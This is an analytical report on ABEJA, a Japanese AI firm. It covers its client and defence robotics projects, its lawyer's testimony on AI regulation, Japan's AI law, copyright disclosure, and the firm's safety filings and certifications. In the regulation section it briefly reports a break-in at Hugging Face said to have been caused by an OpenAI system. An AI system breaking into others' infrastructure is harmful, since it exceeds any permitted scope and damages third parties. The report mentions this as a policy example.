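On 2 February 2026, ABEJA announced a finished "AI planner" that it had developed with Fuji Television. The system automatically assigns spot advertisements to broadcast slots, a job that had depended on the skill of particular employees. ABEJA says it makes the work much more efficient. The task suits the company's method well because advertising is central to a commercial broadcaster and employees can correct a schedule before it airs.

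Other client projects are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 ABEJA began working with Tochigi Bank on digital technology and AI. In September ABEJA and Sinko Industries started testing a system that automatically checks design drawings for air conditioners and similar equipment. ABEJA takes part in quite a few trials, although it promises to do without them.

### Robots, vehicles and space

In April 2026 ABEJA renamed its business from "digital platform" to "enterprise platform" to show that it was no longer confined to digital work. The main addition is what the industry calls physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. According to Nakanishi, ABEJA sees this as its next source of growth in two to three years. Most of the projects so far are studies or tests, as the company's announcements from 2026 show:

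| Date | Client | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Defence ministry's procurement agency | Could VLA models drive unmanned ground vehicles? | Study |
| 4 February | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Would joint research on using VLA models be feasible? | Preliminary study |
| 19 February | NTT East | How to use robot models, and which movements are possible | Evaluation |
| 16 July | JAXA, the Japanese space agency | Speech recognition for a flying camera robot | Demonstration |
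| 31 August | Murata Manufacturing | Automating laboratory experiments | Technical test |
| 3 September | JR East | Automated deliveries inside a Tokyo development | Support for introduction |
| 10 September | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Making unmanned aircraft more autonomous with AI agents | Support for testing |
| 15 September | Defence ministry's procurement agency | More work on VLA models and how to manage them | Test and planning |

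A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If the instruction is to drive to a gate and stop behind a truck, the model has to recognise both and then produce the right steering and speed. An ordinary robot program needs separate rules for each situation, whereas a VLA model may handle instructions and scenes that nobody programmed in advance. This makes it attractive for driving on rough ground, where there are no lane markings.

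One difficulty is that large models understand a scene better but take longer to respond. A vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in a second, so it cannot rely on a model that reacts only once a second. In the plan that newmo submitted for its driverless taxis, a model with 4 to 10 billion parameters interprets the scene about once a second, while a much smaller one controls the car 20 to 50 times a second.

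The January defence contract was to study whether such models could be used in unmanned ground vehicles. The September contract adds preparation for "VLAOps", ABEJA's term for managing VLA models from end to end. Software companies already have similar routines for ordinary AI models, typically covering training data, testing, updates and monitoring. As part of the contract, ABEJA is to produce a set of requirements for VLAOps. This work fits Okada's description of the ABEJA Platform, quoted by Nakanishi, as the roads, traffic lights and control tower of the AI world.

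Nakanishi compares ABEJA with Palantir, the American company that supplies data software to armed forces and large firms, and argues that ABEJA's ability to meet strict security rules will bring it more public work. The defence agency's second contract gives this some support, because the agency would have had little reason to order more work if it had learned nothing useful from the first study. But armed forces have used Palantir's software for years, while ABEJA's two contracts are for studying and testing a technology, so on this evidence matching Palantir is still an ambition.

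ABEJA's project for JAXA went further than a study. The company supplied a speech-recognition system for Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot for the International Space Station, and demonstrated that the robot could operate despite background noise. Speech recognition is more mature than VLA models and does a smaller job. It identifies what an astronaut has said, while other software moves the robot.

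ABEJA's work for JR East is the closest to everyday use. It is helping the railway company introduce automated deliveries at Takanawa Gateway City, a large development in Tokyo. A building is an easier place to start than open ground or the air, because its owner controls the routes and a delivery robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong.

### Lending people to Noetra

On 17 July 2026 ABEJA announced that it had also joined an effort to build a much more general model, a Japanese multimodal foundation model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Noetra, a state-backed venture, is working on the model with others, and ABEJA said it was seconding data scientists to Noetra to work on the core of the research.

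This lets ABEJA stay close to the development of large models for less money than training one itself. Its employees learn how to build a model that the company could not afford to build alone, and can bring that experience back. Robotics work could benefit too, because a vision-language-action (VLA) model usually starts from a model that already understands images and language. The drawback is that ABEJA has fewer skilled people for its own projects, which matters in such a small company.

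In August ABEJA joined another NEDO-funded project, led by CODAS, an association concerned with control over data. The project aims to find efficient ways to train AI while keeping the data confidential, and ABEJA is to work on LLMs for particular industries. If the project succeeds, it could ease a problem from the third GENIAC round, in which ABEJA's model had to stay private because of the client data that made it useful.

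### What the announcements leave out

ABEJA's announcements are good evidence that a contract exists, because it is a listed company and the clients it names would object if it invented work for them. The announcements are much weaker evidence of results, because most appear before there are any. Of thirteen announcements about named clients and public agencies between December 2025 and September 2026, nine reported a new contract, study, test or partnership. Only three, about Fuji Television, JAXA and Murata, reported work that ABEJA had already done. The remaining one reported continuing support for JR East.

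A company also has little reason to issue a press release when a study leads to no further work. In February, ABEJA began examining whether joint research with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on VLA models was feasible. Its September contract with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is for AI agents for unmanned aircraft. This second order suggests that the customer was satisfied with ABEJA, but not that the VLA research went ahead.

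## What ABEJA and Okada have said about AI risk and regulation

ABEJA's most detailed public statement on AI regulation came from its lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa. On 10 September 2024 he testified to the Cabinet Office's study group on AI rules, which was considering whether Japan needed an AI law. According to his slides, he handles ABEJA's AI contracts, manages its internal AI risks and advises clients on theirs. METI lists him in the working group for its AI Guidelines for Business.

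Yutaka Matsuo, one of ABEJA's technical advisers, chaired the study group, and Arisa Ema, a member of ABEJA's ethics committee, also attended, according to the group's minutes (AI制度研究会, 2024). Furukawa recommended combining existing laws with "soft law", meaning guidelines that are not legally binding.

### Risk and use

Furukawa argued that nobody can judge an AI risk without knowing what the AI is for. A film service that recommends a non-existent "Titanic 2" does little harm, but a similar error in a medical manual could hurt a patient. He concluded that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He also said that face recognition and translation were general-purpose and had existed for years, in response to the argument that generative AI needs its own rules because it is general-purpose.

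His view suits the systems ABEJA builds, which do a known job for a known client, but not the most powerful general models, because some of their risks arise before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can find and exploit security holes is dangerous as soon as criminals can get it. They would ignore a law on how to use it, but its developer can test and restrict it first. With an open-weight model, the developer can do this only before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Face recognition is also a poor comparison because it does one task in many places, while a large language model can do tasks its developer never planned.

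This objection has become stronger since 2024. In October 2026 Takahiro Anno, leader of the political party Team Mirai, warned that models with strong cyberattack abilities were spreading (ITmedia, 2026). *OpenAI幹部が明かす“AI暴走事故”の教訓* (Shimada, 2026) refers to a break-in at Hugging Face about three months earlier, caused by an OpenAI system. Rules for hiring or medicine would have done little to prevent that break-in.

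ABEJA's medical project is a milder example, because the safety of the finished models depended heavily on the original model. A client's risk therefore depends partly on what the original model's developer did before anyone knew what the client wanted.

### Existing laws

Furukawa told the study group that existing laws covered much of the risk from AI. Sex discrimination in hiring, for example, is illegal whether a manager or a program is responsible. He wanted the government to state plainly that such laws apply to AI, which would also correct the impression that Japan had no rules. He thought the bigger problem was a shortage of people who could recognise the risks of a particular use. He asked for training and for published examples of risk reviews. Clients are reluctant to let ABEJA publish their reviews, so he thought government backing would help.

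One member of the study group agreed that the government should clearly tell ministries to apply current law to AI. Others doubted this would be enough. Older laws often assume that a person is acting, and one member raised the example of driverless cars.

The government is still working on such gaps. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か*, reports that an expert panel met for the first time on 24 November. The panel is considering who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, for instance when an agent orders more than the budget allows, and how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do. Legislators have to fill these gaps, but they could do so by amending one law at a time, as Furukawa would prefer.

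### Tests, watermarks and size limits

Furukawa opposed compulsory red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and compulsory watermarking, which means putting a hidden mark in its output. He said that neither had settled standards, that their effectiveness was uncertain, and that large foreign developers had most of the expertise. Small subcontractors, which do much of Japan's AI development, could not comply.

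His claim about watermarking was well supported. In October 2023, Okazaki, a technical expert, had told the government's intellectual property committee that anyone could build a model that adds no watermark, according to the minutes of *AI時代の知的財産権検討会* (2023).

The case against compulsory red-teaming is weaker. A law can require developers to test their models and publish what they did without prescribing a method. Waiting for a standard also does nothing to spread the expertise. The partners in the medical project ran such tests, so a Japanese group can do this work, although that group had state funding and included several universities. Furukawa asked for standards that small companies could meet, so his objection was partly about timing.

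He also opposed rules that apply only above a certain number of parameters or amount of computing power. He argued that developers would shrink their models to just below the limit and would have less reason to attempt the most advanced work.

How much this matters depends on the limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, N, by the number of training tokens, D, and by six. For the Japanese training of ABEJA's 32-billion-parameter model, this gives:

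$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (100\times10^{9}) \approx 1.9\times10^{22}$$

That is about 1/500 of the European threshold. Alibaba had trained the original model on up to 18 trillion tokens. Including that training brings the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold, so a limit at this level would not have affected ABEJA.

A better objection is that size is a poor measure of danger. Fujimura, who represented Preferred Networks at the same meeting, said that data quality was becoming more important than size. His company's small model later matched a far larger one. Legislators would have to revise any size limit regularly, but they could still use one to decide which models to examine more closely.

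### Disclosure and reporting to the state

Furukawa accepted that developers should inform the companies that build on their models, but he doubted that most disclosure proposals had considered what those companies would do with the information. A client cannot tell from a score on test data how a model will perform on the client's own work, and ABEJA's own MT-Bench results have this limitation. Furukawa also asked whether any users could analyse such a score. He thought it more important to try a system, study the effects and extend it gradually. This is sensible advice, and ABEJA sells this approach as "human in the loop".

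But disclosure also helps people other than end users. ABEJA chooses foreign models for its clients, and it can choose better if developers publish their training data and safety tests. Researchers and regulators can use the same information. A member of the study group suggested a similar division of work, in which developers disclose information and users judge the risk.

Furukawa wanted more law in one area. He questioned whether Japan knew enough about its own situation to debate regulation, and called for legislation on reporting duties and state powers to investigate. This proposal appears on his slides but not in the study group's summary of his talk. Fujimura, by contrast, warned that heavy reporting duties would cost start-ups too much. Good reporting could reveal whether general models need rules of their own.

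### The law that Japan passed

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an AI law that resembles Furukawa's recommendations in most respects. It relies on government guidelines and leaves existing laws in place. It does not require red-teaming or watermarking, and it sets no size threshold. The state can investigate, but the bill contained no penalties, according to an Asahi Shimbun headline quoted in *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (2025). Companies must cooperate with government measures but have no general duty to report, so the law is weaker on reporting than Furukawa wanted.

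The resemblance does not show that he influenced the law. The study group heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to its interim report, *中間とりまとめ*. Fujimura had also recommended soft law and existing legislation. The interim report puts systemic risk, threats to life and national security under a separate heading, so the group did not treat every risk as an ordinary matter for one industry.

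Other advice to the government left more room for binding rules. Atsushi Okada (2023), a lawyer and not ABEJA's founder, told the government's AI Strategy Council that a suitable law could protect people's rights and make business more predictable. Ogawa (2024) found from interviews and a survey that Japanese companies and citizens broadly accepted stricter rules for greater risks. That finding does not favour Furukawa's approach over Europe's, because the European AI Act also sets rules by level of risk.

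### The argument over copyright

In April 2026 Furukawa presented the views of ABEJA and ten other companies on a draft government code about copyright and transparency in generative AI. Under the draft, companies would either follow each principle or explain why they had not. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the draft did not make clear what counted as an adequate explanation.

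Furukawa went further, arguing that the draft contained requirements that the European AI Act does not, and that it did not fit the disclosure system the G7 countries already had. He said that publishing a model's architecture would not protect anyone's copyright, and that naming specific training data could expose a developer's know-how. He also pointed out that copyright owners already sue without such disclosure.

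The point about architecture is convincing, but the one about lawsuits is not. Copyright owners can sue without knowing what data a developer used, but copying will be harder to prove. Okazaki explained in 2023 that outsiders cannot see the training data behind a model such as ChatGPT, so only its developer can compare the output with that data. ABEJA has published the main sources and amounts of data for its Mixtral training, which shows that a developer can disclose a good deal without naming every document.

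According to the summary of the intellectual property committee's November 2025 meeting, some members had the opposite worry, that Japanese companies would follow a voluntary code while the largest foreign platforms ignored it or gave empty explanations. One suggestion was a legal right to keep work out of training data.

### ABEJA's account of its own safeguards

ABEJA described its safety procedures in a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, which it filed on 18 November 2025. The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Participating companies answer, voluntarily, a standard list of questions about how they manage AI risks.

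Before developing an AI system, ABEJA's staff must consult the legal team, which assesses the risks and decides how to reduce them. ABEJA also consulted outside advisers before development. The system must pass predefined tests before release, and ABEJA may retrain a model based on the results. Large-scale additional training goes through similar steps. Anyone can report a flaw on the public page where ABEJA publishes a model, but the company offers no rewards for reports.

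Starting the review before development is a good idea, because a plan is easier to change than a finished system. But ABEJA gave few details of the tests. When asked about methods such as red-teaming, it said it looks for industry-accepted ones in the literature. It did not name any, give a pass mark or report a result, so a client could not use the answer to compare ABEJA with a competitor. Furukawa had criticised this sort of disclosure a year earlier.

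Two of ABEJA's other answers are weak. It said it prevents output that resembles copyrighted training data by using an enormous volume of data. A large volume makes copying any one text less likely, but models can still memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times. On privacy, it said it basically trains only on public information. But public web pages contain personal details, and ABEJA's agent projects use clients' private data, which need separate protection.

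ABEJA also stated that it had not yet upgraded the version of any model. Its Hugging Face list casts doubt on this, because it includes versions 0.1 and 1.0 of the Japanese 32B model, both last updated in spring 2025, and a Mixtral model labelled "202408" alongside several from April 2024. ABEJA may count each of these as a separate model, but it still did not answer the question of how its safety documents reflect important new releases.

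### The ethics committee

ABEJA set up an outside ethics committee, called Ethical Approach to AI, on 30 July 2019. Shibayama (2019) explains why in *Ethical Approach to AI （EAA） における取組み*. Foreign staff had noticed that some practices that raised no concern in Japan, such as using algorithms to screen job applicants or score borrowers, could seem ethically doubtful in Singapore. ABEJA's lawyers were seeing projects that were probably legal but might damage the company's reputation. Engineers wanted to know how far they could go in classifying people by race, and how they should obtain pictures of faces for training.

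The committee met every six to eight weeks and discussed real cases as well as general principles. It could advise ABEJA but not make decisions. Shibayama describes all four original members as outsiders, although one of them, Hitoshi Matsubara, was also a technical adviser to the company. An early list of candidates was mostly Japanese men, and ABEJA widened it after foreign staff objected. ABEJA now lists seven members, including Matsubara. The committee discussed a specific project at its third meeting, but Shibayama does not report what the committee advised or whether ABEJA followed the advice.

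ABEJA has also published an AI policy on its website and appointed a head of AI risk management, who gives seminars to all staff.

### What the certificates cover

On 29 July 2026 ABEJA announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Gunji (2026) explains in *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* that a certifier audits a company against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Japan's accreditation body approved its first two certifiers for this standard in January 2026.

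According to ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*, the certificate shows that an organisation has set up, applied and maintained a system for managing AI. An auditor might check that ABEJA assesses risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records of its tests, but does not certify that a particular model is accurate or safe. ABEJA's car-repair agent could give wrong advice about brakes even if the company had followed every procedure the standard requires.

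On 18 August ABEJA announced a second certificate, the Japan Deep Learning Association's "C certification". The consulting firm IGPI, which obtained the same certificate, describes it in *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026) as a check of an organisation's AI governance against the association's criteria. Like the first certificate, it does not cover how models behave.

ABEJA has ties to the association that assessed it. The company helped found the association, Okada has sat on its board, and Furukawa has sat on one of its committees. There is no sign that ABEJA received special treatment, but the ISO certificate is better evidence of good management, provided that an accredited body issued it.

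### Human rights and defence work

In its Hiroshima filing, ABEJA said it does not develop or accept contracts for AI that "poses human rights issues". Ten weeks later it announced the first of its 2026 defence contracts, on unmanned ground vehicles.

These contracts may be consistent with the pledge. The contracts are for studies and tests, and an unmanned vehicle can carry supplies or keep soldiers out of danger. But the same technology could help guide a weapon, and the filing does not define a human rights issue or mention military work. A search found no explanation by ABEJA of how it applies the pledge to defence contracts. By Furukawa's reasoning, the risk depends on the use, so ABEJA would need to say which military uses it would accept or refuse.

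### Okada's own statements

Furukawa spoke for ABEJA, so his testimony does not show what Okada personally thinks. Okada's recent statements to the government are mainly about economic strategy. In his slides of 12 February 2026 for the Japan Growth Strategy Council's working group, he compared AI to a "divine wind" that could rescue a country with a shrinking population. He warned that Japan would decline into a "digital tenant farmer" if it did nothing. He thought Japan could not soon beat the richest foreign companies in language AI, but should stay close enough to challenge them when an opportunity came.

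He also called dependence on foreign companies for data infrastructure a major economic security risk, and urged the government to support domestic suppliers. ABEJA would benefit from such support, but the argument is still reasonable, since a foreign company could raise prices or withdraw a service that a factory needs every day. ABEJA's use of French and Chinese open-weight models carries less of this risk, because the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

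Okada takes no position on AI regulation in these slides or in those of 3 April. The closest he comes to discussing safety is his proposal that people hand work over to AI gradually, but he presents it mainly as a way to start using AI sooner.

Okada has held posts that gave him opportunities to influence policy on copyright and data protection, but these posts don't show what his opinions are. He belonged to the intellectual property committee that Okazaki addressed at its first meeting, but he missed that meeting and, according to the December 2023 minutes, the fourth. A search found no statements by Okada on severe AI risk.
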